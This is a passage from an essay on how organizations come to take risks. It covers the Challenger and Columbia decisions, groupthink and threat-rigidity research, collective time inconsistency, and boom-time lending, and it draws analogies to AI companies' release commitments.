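*Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, the memoir Allan McDonald wrote with the historian James Hansen, puts production pressure back at the center of the story. McDonald was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, and he kept arguing with Mulloy while the managers in Utah conferred. He testified that he could understand why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was supposed to be qualified for. Mulloy replied that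 the 40°F requirement applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm for hours even in extreme cold. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

His account is strong evidence against any claim that everyone involved saw the launch as routine, but weaker evidence about what Mulloy believed. Mulloy may have read the 40°F requirement as he did because he was straining to meet a schedule, or because he sincerely thought the seals had a wide safety margin.

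### The case for slow erosion

Vaughan first suspected, like many readers of the Commission's report, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls testing this by checking the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures. Managers had followed the rules in all three cases. She then reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985, using a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

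She calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated anomalies as normal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA's engineers could not monitor the rings in flight, so they examined them afterwards, made a repair and flew again. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the damage began to look like an acceptable risk.

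The Commission's own history of the seals fits this description well.

| Date | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the backup ring could fail to seal | Changed the joint's safety rating, then waived the requirement for a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary rings | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
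| January 1985 | Gas leaked past four primary rings and heat reached a backup | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

Most of these steps had some engineering behind them. NASA accepted 0.090 inches of erosion because Thiokol had calculated that it would go no deeper, and a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5 percent. But the original design allowed for no erosion, so the damage was also evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette and said NASA lowered its standards because "we got away with it last time".

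Experiments in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) suggest that this mistake is common. In one, people including NASA staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. They rated him about as highly when only luck kept a design flaw from ruining the mission as when nothing went wrong, but lower when the same flaw destroyed the mission.

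In another experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on despite a forecast of a severe storm. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more likely to drive on. Surviving a storm can be evidence that a rover is sturdy, but it can also be luck.

Erosion explains only part of the decision, because several people never accepted the new standard. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had called the joint design unacceptable in 1977. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the position on the joint had been "mistakenly accepted" and that a failure could kill people. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" A process that takes years also cannot easily explain a reversal within a few hours. Erosion better explains why Mulloy and Hardy found Thiokol's first recommendation so unreasonable, since they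 had already approved flights after worse news about the seals than a cold forecast.

### The rules NASA already had

Under NASA's 1977 requirements, most shuttle systems had to be able to end the mission safely after one failure. In 1980 NASA rated the booster joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. NASA removed the R in December 1982 because it could not rely on the backup ring. The joint no longer met the 1977 requirement, so NASA could use it only with a waiver, a formal decision to proceed even though a criterion is not met.

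Senior managers at NASA headquarters and in the shuttle program granted the waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed for headquarters, recalled that people thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. He denied that the waiver was connected with the coming flight, but two other managers told the Commission that it had allowed the flight to go ahead. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager, had assumed there would be a working backup most of the time. Much of the paperwork still showed the old rating five weeks after the accident.

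The launch constraint of July 1985 was a second rule. After a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, Mulloy and a committee at Marshall formally designated the problem a bar to launching. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy instead described it as a requirement to present the latest data at each readiness review and check that they fell within the project's experience.

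Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger. His reason was that a stronger leak test was supposed to guarantee that the primary ring could seal. But according to the Commission's flight table, gas eroded nozzle rings on four of those six flights and got past them on two. NASA's rules also required the project to tell the program manager about launch constraints, and the Commission found that it had not. Vaughan's explanation has to account for at least this one apparent breach. Confusion may have caused it, because in 1983 NASA had sharply reduced the problems that projects had to report upward.

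Before the January 1986 launch, Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear old problems from its tracking system. Thiokol proposed closing the problem that had led to the constraint, although work on a solution was still under way. When the Commission asked a Thiokol engineer why he had supported this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but five days before the launch someone mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Challenger therefore flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver. Enforcing the constraint properly might not have saved Challenger, because the constraint arose from a nozzle joint and the joint that failed was between two segments.

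NASA's launch commit criteria, the list of conditions for going ahead on launch day, included no limit on the temperature of the joints. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new criterion "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the existing ones, and that the new one might rule out launching until April. His complaint is close to an argument for precommitment, since he wanted to keep the rules that NASA had set in calmer times.

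That morning, an inspection team also measured about 8°F on part of the right booster and did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature. The weather in the recovery area violated a criterion, but it was only advisory, and Aldrich decided to proceed.

### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which failed as the shuttle returned to Earth. NASA's design requirements did not allow the shuttle to shed debris that could endanger it. But foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found schedule pressure, this time from a deadline for the International Space Station.

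The board's report supports Vaughan's explanation, but she was not neutral. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The foam's history is still good evidence of slow erosion because it doesn't depend on her interpretation. In both cases, NASA began with a requirement that ruled out the damage, then kept flying as the damage recurred.

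### Which rule would have helped

The evidence for slow erosion is better than the evidence for go fever. Documents written over the years before the accident record the changing standard, while most of what we know about the mood of the final evening comes from people who already knew the outcome. But some kind of pressure probably affected the reversal, and a rule against such reversals could have stopped this launch.

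The simplest such rule would have been a minimum temperature for the joints. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Thiokol had the bench tests on cold rubber by June 1985, so its engineers could have proposed a limit that summer, without a countdown under way. But they would have had to recognize that cold was the danger, and a temperature limit would not have protected against a hazard nobody had thought of.

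A more general rule would forbid launching outside the conditions the equipment had been tested in, unless senior managers approved an exception. McDonald thought the launch criteria already worked this way. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have treated the lack of a temperature limit as permission to launch. NASA could also have required that any recommendation against launching go to Aldrich and Moore, even if the contractor later withdrew it. The decision would still have been a matter of judgment, but Aldrich and Moore would have had the information they lacked.

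None of these rules would have stopped NASA from gradually accepting more seal damage. Gas had damaged seals on warm days too, and the managers who redefined acceptable damage had months between flights to think. To prevent this gradual change, NASA would have needed a damage limit that the booster project could not change or waive by itself. Each waiver could have expired after one flight, and every new request could have shown the original standard and the number of earlier waivers next to the latest damage. A reviewer in late 1985 would then have compared the ring damage with the original standard, which allowed no erosion, instead of with damage from the previous flight.

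Moving the decision to a higher level would not have been enough. Headquarters approved the 1983 waiver, but it did so only days before a launch and believed the boosters were among the safer parts of the shuttle. The reviewers would have needed their own engineers and the authority to ground the fleet. They would also have had to accept a long delay, because Thompson estimated in August 1985 that some permanent repairs would take several years.

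## Does the psychology of individuals apply to organizations?

Groups decided to launch Challenger, but most of the experiments on hunger, stress and craving tested people choosing alone. The results matter for a launch decision only if groups make similar mistakes.

The psychologist Irving Janis thought that groups avoid stressful questions as individuals do, and in the early 1970s he named the problem groupthink. He and his colleague Leon Mann argued that people think in a "hot" way about vital, emotional questions, and protect themselves from the stress by searching less, misreading warnings and making excuses. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) summarizes their view of groupthink as the same avoidance by a whole group.

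### Janis's model

Janis took his cases mainly from American foreign policy. He studied the decisions that left Pearl Harbor unprepared, sent troops into North Korea, launched the Bay of Pigs invasion and escalated the Vietnam War. He compared them with two he thought were made well, on the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

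In his model, groupthink requires a cohesive group, but cohesion alone doesn't cause it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its leader pushes a favorite option, if it has no methodical way of making decisions, or if its members share a background and ideology. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

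Members then begin to care more about agreeing than about being right. Janis listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and morally in the right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, assume that everyone else agrees, and pressure anyone who openly disagrees. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. As a result, the group considers few options, gathers little information, reads it selectively and makes no backup plan.

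An AI company whose staff share a mission, work in secret and fear a rival would meet several of these conditions. Whether that is worrying depends on which parts of the model are true.

### What the tests found

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory experiments. The experiments found mostly weak effects or none from cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition. Experimenters had tried to create cohesion by grouping friends together, telling strangers that they were compatible, or offering a prize to the best group. In three studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. A meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though its data suggested that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound mainly by liking one another.

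The evidence about leaders is much better. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups of students had to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's, although their members agreed with it less in private. In another experiment, reported in *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions discussed fewer facts and decided sooner.

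Aldag and Fuller object that part of this is true almost by definition, since a group whose leader discourages alternatives will naturally discuss few of them. But the definition doesn't explain the private disagreement in Leana's groups. That disagreement suggests that some doubts survive a bad meeting and would come out if somebody asked each member separately. Asking won't always work, though. The psychologist Clark McCauley reviewed six of Janis's groupthink decisions and found that members had gone along despite private doubts in only two. In the other four they had come to believe in the decision, so a secret ballot would have revealed no dissent.

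Some evidence also suggests that poor procedures do harm. In two experiments, the groups that disagreed least were highly cohesive and either lacked an adequate procedure or had been told to limit debate. In one experiment, those groups also made the worst decisions, though this appeared only when the researchers reclassified the groups by how cohesive their members said they were. A third experiment found no effect on decision quality. The jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions but had a methodical procedure and no leader pushing a verdict. Researchers who studied the jury found no symptoms of groupthink.

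For a company with a launch date, the most relevant part of the groupthink model is the effect of threat and time pressure. Esser reports that neither threat nor time pressure predicted groupthink in two reanalyses of the historical cases, McCauley's and a larger one by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless. All eight of McCauley's decisions involved a serious outside threat, so he could not compare them with decisions made without one, and Tetlock's team had only ten cases to estimate a chain of causes from.

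Marlene Turner and colleagues created a threat in the laboratory by telling some groups that they would be filmed and that the video would be shown in training classes if they did poorly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups did better when they had a ready excuse for failing. This suggests that fear of looking bad caused some of the poor decisions, and that the excuse removed that fear without giving the groups more time.

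The most complete test is Park's (2000) *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*. Park filmed 64 groups of four people, measured all 24 variables in the model and checked 23 of its predictions, of which two held. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one would appear to hold by chance alone. However, the groups were formed only for the experiment, while Janis was writing about people who had worked together for a long time. A sample of 64 groups could also be too small to detect modest effects.

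Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a recent crisis. The symptoms of groupthink fell into two sets. Teams that reported pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalization also reported more defects in how they made decisions (a correlation of 0.44), but their results were not clearly worse. Teams that had felt invulnerable, united and morally right reported fewer defects and better results (0.47).

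So confidence and unity may help a team get through a crisis, even though Janis counted them as symptoms of groupthink. But the employees rated their own performance after the event, and people whose team has just succeeded probably remember it as more united than it was. Choi and Kim also acknowledge that their questions about unity and confidence formed an unreliable scale.

### Counting groupthink in the Challenger decision

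Esser had earlier tried to measure groupthink in the Challenger launch. He and Lindoerfer searched the presidential commission's report for statements relevant to Janis's conditions, symptoms and defects. Of the 88 statements they coded, twice as many indicated groupthink as indicated its absence. The ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch and then stayed high.

The ratio can't be interpreted without the same count for a launch that succeeded or one that NASA postponed. The commission was explaining a disaster, so its report was bound to cover more of what went wrong than what went right. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that they had no such comparison and that their results might fit any theory of bad decision-making. Aldag and Fuller add that the coders found no statements about cohesion, Janis's central condition, and that any group's opinions will converge as it nears a decision.

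The wider literature has the same weakness, because researchers usually pick a fiasco and then look for symptoms of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly infer that the process was bad too. Good processes can also end badly. Tetlock's team judged that American officials had planned the failed 1980 hostage rescue in Iran carefully, and that their process didn't fit groupthink.

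A fairly modest part of the groupthink model has held up. Groups tend to consider less when their leaders announce what they want, or when they have no orderly way of hearing objections. A company could act on this without accepting the rest of the model. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their preferences at first, and that groups hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching preliminary agreement.

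### Threat rigidity

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a simpler mechanism, which they called threat rigidity. When something threatens people's vital interests, they take in less information, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push them toward the response they know best. Staw and colleagues thought this happened to individuals, groups and organizations, though they based the idea on earlier studies and collected no new data.

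The threat rigidity paper noted that all of Janis's cases involved an outside threat, so the threat, rather than cohesion, may have caused the trouble, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. The paper also predicted that the effect would depend on where people think the threat comes from. A group that faces an outside danger and expects to win will unite behind its leaders. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, dissent will appear and control will loosen.

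If they are right, a rival's new model would unite people at an AI company behind the launch, while an alarming test result might divide them. A company could easily face both in the same week, and the theory doesn't predict which effect would be stronger.

Rigidity, or falling back on what worked before, is sensible when the situation resembles earlier ones but dangerous when it doesn't. A company that has released a dozen models safely knows how to release another, but that experience may mislead it when a new model has an ability the others lacked.

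An early test supported only half of the theory. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly had teams play a management simulation called Tycoon under different levels of threat. Aldag and Fuller report that greater threat increased stress and restricted the teams' use of information, but did not concentrate control in fewer hands. Clark Gilbert's later work on companies facing sudden change complicates the theory further. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert found that seeing the change as a threat made decision-makers willing to move money and staff, but made their routines more rigid. An AI developer that feels threatened might similarly double its spending on a new model but put it through the same safety review as the last one.

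Researchers have cited threat rigidity for four decades without developing it much. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that many studies had strayed from the theory's core arguments. They called for research on which threats make organizations rigid and under what conditions. Until then, the theory is a reason to check for missing information under threat, but it gives no estimate of how much is missing.

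### Where groups do better

Other experiments suggest that groups avoid some of the mistakes that individuals make. Charness and Sutter's review of the economic evidence, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), found that groups' choices are closer than individuals' to those game theory predicts. In one of the review's examples, people judge whether Linda, once a student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85 percent of individuals got this wrong, and the error rate fell when people answered in twos and threes (Conversable Economist, *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals*, 2012).

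The case for precommitment depends more on whether people stick to their plans. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2016) tested this in *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions*, both with single sets of choices and by following people over time. Individuals were neither patient nor consistent, but groups were patient and highly consistent. Exchanging information helped the groups settle on stable decisions.

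*Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups* (2021) offers a likely reason. In that study, groups of three also behaved more patiently than individuals, because at least one member had a lot to gain from waiting. An AI company might copy this by giving a say in the release decision to someone whose pay and reputation don't suffer from a delay.

Companies making real release decisions have further protections that a hungry office worker lacks. The decisions take weeks, so a bad mood has time to pass. Many people contribute to them, and anyone can consult the test reports and memos to see what the company believed before the final meeting.

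But the advantage of groups has limits, some of which concern the problems a launch creates. *Suggested further reading*, Charness and Sutter's companion list of studies, reports mixed results on whether groups take more risk than individuals. Groups violated the standard rules of rational choice under risk about as often as individuals did. They also overbid roughly as much in auctions, so deciding as a group may offer little protection against rivalry.

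Groups also trust one another less than individuals do. In the "trust game", a player can pass money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. Both can gain if the first player is generous and the partner is fair. Conversable Economist notes that groups pass on less than individuals do and return less. Two AI companies that would both be safer if they slowed down may therefore find it harder to rely on each other than two people would, even if each company reasons well about its own interests.

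### A few people at the end

The number of people who work on a release can also be misleading, because a handful of executives may make the final decision. Discussion among them can correct an error that one person makes and the others notice, but it does much less to correct a bias they all share. Executives who own stock in the same company and have announced the same launch date are likely to share such a bias.

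In the invented launch example, the manager's bias of 4 caused an average loss of 0.40 units. If five managers instead decide by averaging their estimates, and only one has that bias, it shifts the average by 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.8²/40, or 0.016. If all five have it, the loss is still 0.40, and they may feel more confident than she did because nobody disagreed.

Executives also depend on what others choose to tell them. NASA's top managers didn't hear about Thiokol's objections, so their own calm didn't help. A long written record helps only if somebody reads what the summary omits, and people who know what the leader prefers have a reason to leave things out of the summary. Leana's students held back even though nobody's career depended on the outcome.

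Most of the economic experiments compare calm groups with calm individuals, so they can't show whether a group keeps its advantage over individuals under launch pressure. The FDA's drug approvals are a closer comparison because the agency works under deadlines. It has expert staff and written procedures, but its approvals still bunched near deadlines and in December. Researchers disagree about whether the bunched approvals were worse.

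Some of this psychology seems likely to carry over to organizations, but not the hot-cold empathy gap in its original form. Executives are unlikely to misjudge a launch the way people misjudge a snack. They are more likely to share a mild preference for launching that lasts for weeks, and to hear too little from people who disagree.

### Whose hands does the rule tie?

Even if organizations do make predictable mistakes, the story of Ulysses may be the wrong guide to fixing them. Elster came to this view in his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but a nation has no single self that could do the same. The people who write a constitution often want to restrain somebody else, such as a rival party or a future majority.

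The same objection applies to companies. Suppose a company's founders promise never to release a model above a certain level of danger. If they are still in charge when such a model arrives, they have bound themselves. But the safety staff who pressed for the promise may have wanted to restrain the founders, and the rule will limit the returns of later investors, who had no part in writing it. The commitment that Saunders and his colleagues sought at OpenAI was largely an attempt by employees to bind executives.

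The usual justification for precommitment is that "we will judge badly later". Having different managers in charge later undermines this, because the claim becomes "they will judge badly", and those managers can fairly reply that they simply disagree.

The best answer starts from a result by Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. They prove that a group can reverse its own plans even if every member is perfectly consistent. In their example, Constantine and Patience share everything and choose whatever gives the larger total benefit. Each day of delay reduces a benefit to half its value for Constantine and to 0.8 of its value for Patience. They can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow:

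10 + 10 = 20 today, against 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 tomorrow.

So they take the 10. Now move both options one day into the future:

10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, against 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35.

This time they plan to wait for the 15. But when the next day comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10, even though neither of them has changed their mind or become excited. This happens because Constantine cares little about either option while both are distant, so Patience's view counts for more. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, his impatience has its full effect.

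Jackson and Yariv show that this problem is general. If members discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement will be inconsistent over time unless it follows one member's preferences. The consistent groups in the laboratory don't contradict this, since discussion may have led them to adopt their most patient member's view. When Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of others with different levels of patience, about three quarters of the choosers were inconsistent in a way that favored the present, and fewer than two percent were consistent.

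So a company can have good reason to expect reversals, and to want a rule against them, without having a single self. But this answers only part of Elster's objection. Suppose Patience proposes a binding promise to wait for the 15. By her own reckoning she gains 1.6 units (9.6 instead of 8), while Constantine loses 1.25 (3.75 instead of 5). The promise raises their total, but Patience would still be binding Constantine.

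Constantine might accept if she offered him something worth more than 1.25 in return, which she could do. A company can make the same kind of bargain. Investors who learn about the limit before they put money in can pay less for their shares. Researchers who care about safety may join because of the promise. Each side then has a claim on the others, so the rule works like a contract, and management shouldn't be able to rewrite it alone, whether or not it counts as self-binding.

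None of these people can consent on behalf of the public, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous release. To protect the public, a rule may have to bind managers who never agreed to it, as ordinary laws do. Supporters of such a rule need to show that the managers would impose risks on others that they have no right to impose. This argument differs from the one about Ulysses, and needs different evidence, because it doesn't depend on managers later regretting their decisions.

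### Three problems and their remedies

If bad judgment is part of the problem, the right rule depends on how it develops.

| Problem | Timescale | Evidence from organizations | Rule that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary distortion | Hours to weeks | Suggestive: approvals cluster near deadlines, but studies disagree about whether they are worse | A delay, then a second decision on the same evidence |
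| Group conformity | One meeting to several months | Mixed: directive leaders narrow discussion in experiments, but the full groupthink model has little support | Private written judgments before the leader speaks, and a direct route to the top for objections |
| Gradual erosion | Months to years | Detailed records from the shuttle program, but from cases that researchers studied because they ended in disaster | A fixed record of the original standard, with outside approval for any change |

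## How lending standards fall in a boom

Banking allows a fairer test of gradual erosion than the shuttle program because economists can follow thousands of banks, including ones that never failed, through good and bad years. Lending is also like releasing a risky product, because the income starts at once but the losses may take years to appear.

### Disaster myopia

A debt crisis broke out among developing countries in August 1982. At the end of that year, borrowers in Brazil owed nine of the largest American banks an average of 49 percent of the banks' capital, and borrowers in Mexico owed another 45 percent. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, attributed such risky lending partly to disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate rare, severe losses because none has happened recently.

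Lending standards fall only when losses are rare. Americans bought about 800 issues of foreign bonds in the 1920s, and there was no major default that decade. In 1937, 84 percent of the bonds were in some degree of default.

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. By the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the defaults of the 1930s had left the business. People also have limited attention, so once a danger seems unlikely enough, they treat its probability as zero. The perceived risk can therefore fall while the true risk rises. Guttentag and Herring cite an analysis of interest rates on loans to five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980. It implied that lenders thought default was becoming less likely in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, all of which later had trouble paying.

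Banks that still see the danger then lose business to competitors that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 3 percent chance each year of a default that would cost lenders 40 percent of what it owes them. A careful bank has to charge an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest to cover the expected loss. A bank that ignores the danger can charge a point less and take the careful bank's customers. It also has a 54 percent chance of getting through the next twenty years without a default, and until one happens it will look like the better-run bank.

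As lenders undercut one another, their margins shrink. They can maintain their returns for a while by holding less capital, and justify this by pointing to other banks that do the same. Inside each bank, the loan officers who bring in profits take influence over policy away from the staff who limit risk. Unlike the normalization of deviance at NASA, this process doesn't require anyone to explain away visible damage.

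Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove their hypothesis, even after a crash, because nobody knows how likely the crash was. A long calm is also some evidence of safety, and they note that when shocks are very far apart, someone who updated her beliefs by the rules of probability would lower her estimate of the risk too.

### Limits that gave way

Some of these banks had set limits in advance, as had others long before them. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted on his debts and ruined the three most important banks in Florence. With this in mind, the Medici bank later wrote strict bans on lending to sovereigns into the agreements that set up its subsidiaries. But it began to make exceptions, and eventually lent heavily to Charles the Bold and Edward IV, whose defaults contributed to its decline.

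American law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, but regulators counted each borrower in a foreign country separately if it could repay from its own local income. This overlooked the main danger, that a country might run short of dollars and all its borrowers might stop paying together. The banks could obey the limit and still lend borrowers in Brazil the equivalent of nearly half their capital.

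A bank's own limit on lending to a country can also fail just when the bank needs it. If the country is about to default, the bank may lend it more to protect the old loans, because it fears an immediate loss more than a larger one later. Many banks thought they could avoid this by making short-term loans and pulling out at the first sign of trouble. One bank might manage that, but a country can't repay all its lenders at once. If well-informed banks try to pull out, they can set off the crisis they feared.

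### What banks forget

In *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, Berger and Udell (2003) propose that lenders lose skill between crises. A loan officer learns from bad loans which warning signs mattered and which contract terms limited the losses. As years pass without a crisis, the bank hires officers who have never seen one, and the experienced officers get out of practice. Internal reviewers also become less useful, because they judge officers largely by their bad loans and have few to examine.

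To test this, Berger and Udell used more than 200,000 annual observations of American banks from 1980 to 2000. For each bank, they found the year within the past decade when its reserves for bad loans had been highest relative to its lending, and counted the years since. Business lending grew about half a percentage point faster for each additional year since that peak. After five years the difference was 2.65 points, compared with average growth of 6.5 percent. The pattern held for banks of all sizes, and remained after adjusting for each bank's health and for conditions affecting all banks that year.

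These data fit the hypothesis but don't test its central claim, because they don't include the loan officers' experience. Banks can also lend faster without making worse loans. The interest rates give a little more support. After five good years, the smallest banks charged about a quarter of a percentage point less, as they might if they could no longer tell weak borrowers from strong ones, but large banks charged about the same as before.

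Berger and Udell also used a quarterly Federal Reserve survey that asked senior loan officers at about 60 large banks whether their standards had changed. Between 1990 and 2000, the officers reported no change 85 percent of the time, and reported tightening nearly twice as often as easing. They were no more likely to report easing when their bank's last bad year was longer ago. Standards at these banks may not have fallen, but if they did, the officers either didn't notice or didn't want to tell their regulator.

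### Shareholders who asked for nothing extra

Banks that expand their lending quickly tend to perform poorly afterwards. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) compared American banks by how much their lending had grown over three years. Between 1973 and 2014, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks underperformed those in the slowest-growing quarter by more than 12 percentage points over the next three years. The fast growers also set aside less for loan losses while they were growing, and had to add to their reserves later.

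Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, found a similar pattern in whole countries, using data on 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. When bank lending had grown rapidly relative to the economy over three years, a later crash in bank shares was more likely.

Their main question was whether shareholders saw this coming. If they had, they would have paid less for bank shares during the boom and earned a higher average return later as compensation for the risk. Instead, average returns were lower. After the largest expansions, those above the 95th percentile, bank shares returned 37.3 percent less over three years than a safe investment would have. A taste for risk can't easily explain this, because even someone who enjoys risk has little reason to accept an expected loss that large. The 37.3 percent figure depends on a small number of extreme booms, but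 the general result also holds for 1950 to 2003, which leaves out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders may have encouraged bankers to take these risks. If so, giving shareholders more control over management would not prevent the next crisis. An AI company's investors might similarly fail to restrain it, even if a disaster would cost them a great deal.

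### Managers who know better

None of this shows what the bankers believed. Rajan (1994) argues in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* that rational managers with short horizons would loosen their standards even if they understood the danger.

Suppose a manager discovers that some of her bank's loans are bad. She can stop lending to these borrowers and report a loss, or lend them more so that they appear to keep up their payments. *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2006) describes Rajan's model of this choice, in which investors compare managers with their peers only in good times. If a competitor has just reported a profit, her loss will look like incompetence, so she hides it. In a recession, investors expect losses everywhere and blame the economy, so she can admit hers with little harm to her reputation. Each bank therefore has a reason to keep lending while the others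 do, and to tighten its standards when they tighten theirs. According to the IMF's summary of the theory (2011), she may also make new loans that she doubts, because holding back would suggest that her bank had run out of good opportunities. Rajan offered evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

*Foreseen Risks* goes further and denies that lending booms involve a mistake or a perverse incentive. In its model, bank managers correctly forecast economic growth and take more risk when good prospects justify it. Lending rises before the rest of the economy does, even though the model assumes that lending has no effect on the economy. So a lending boom before a crash doesn't by itself show that standards were too low. Baron and Xiong's result is harder to explain this way, because shareholders who forecast correctly would not hold shares they expected to lose money on.

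In Rajan's account, managers hide bad loans from the people who set the share price, so the shareholders' optimism is weaker evidence against it. To distinguish this account from disaster myopia, researchers need to know what managers do when nobody is judging them.

### What securitization managers bought for themselves

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the homes that people in the mortgage business bought with their own money. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. If the people doing this knew house prices were about to collapse and carried on for their bonuses, they should at least have protected themselves.

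The researchers took the names of 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and used public records to trace their property dealings. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders and 400 lawyers outside real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses. The lawyers matched the managers in age and location.

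| Purchases of a second or more expensive home, per 100 homeowners | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Stock analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more homes, though people who foresaw a crash would have bought fewer. In 2005, after adjustments for age and for already owning several homes, they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a statistically significant difference. They also bought more than the lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant. In each of these years, the managers sold a home without buying another slightly less often than the analysts did. The gap in purchases was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York.

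The managers' timing cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared what each person earned on housing between 2000 and 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they started with. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued the securities did 6 points worse than managers at firms that invested in them, even though the issuers had the best chance to see what was in the loans.

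This is good evidence that most of these managers didn't expect a general crash in house prices, but weaker evidence that they thought the loans were sound. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who put such securities together called the securities garbage. A manager could have agreed and still bought a house, because while prices keep rising, a borrower who can't pay can sell or refinance.

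Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy", and buying a house is an imperfect measure of what someone believes about the housing market. People also buy houses to live in or to show off, and the managers' average income when they bought had risen by more than a third since the early 2000s. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, though they note that doing so was difficult. They also studied mid-level managers, so the study offers little evidence about chief executives.

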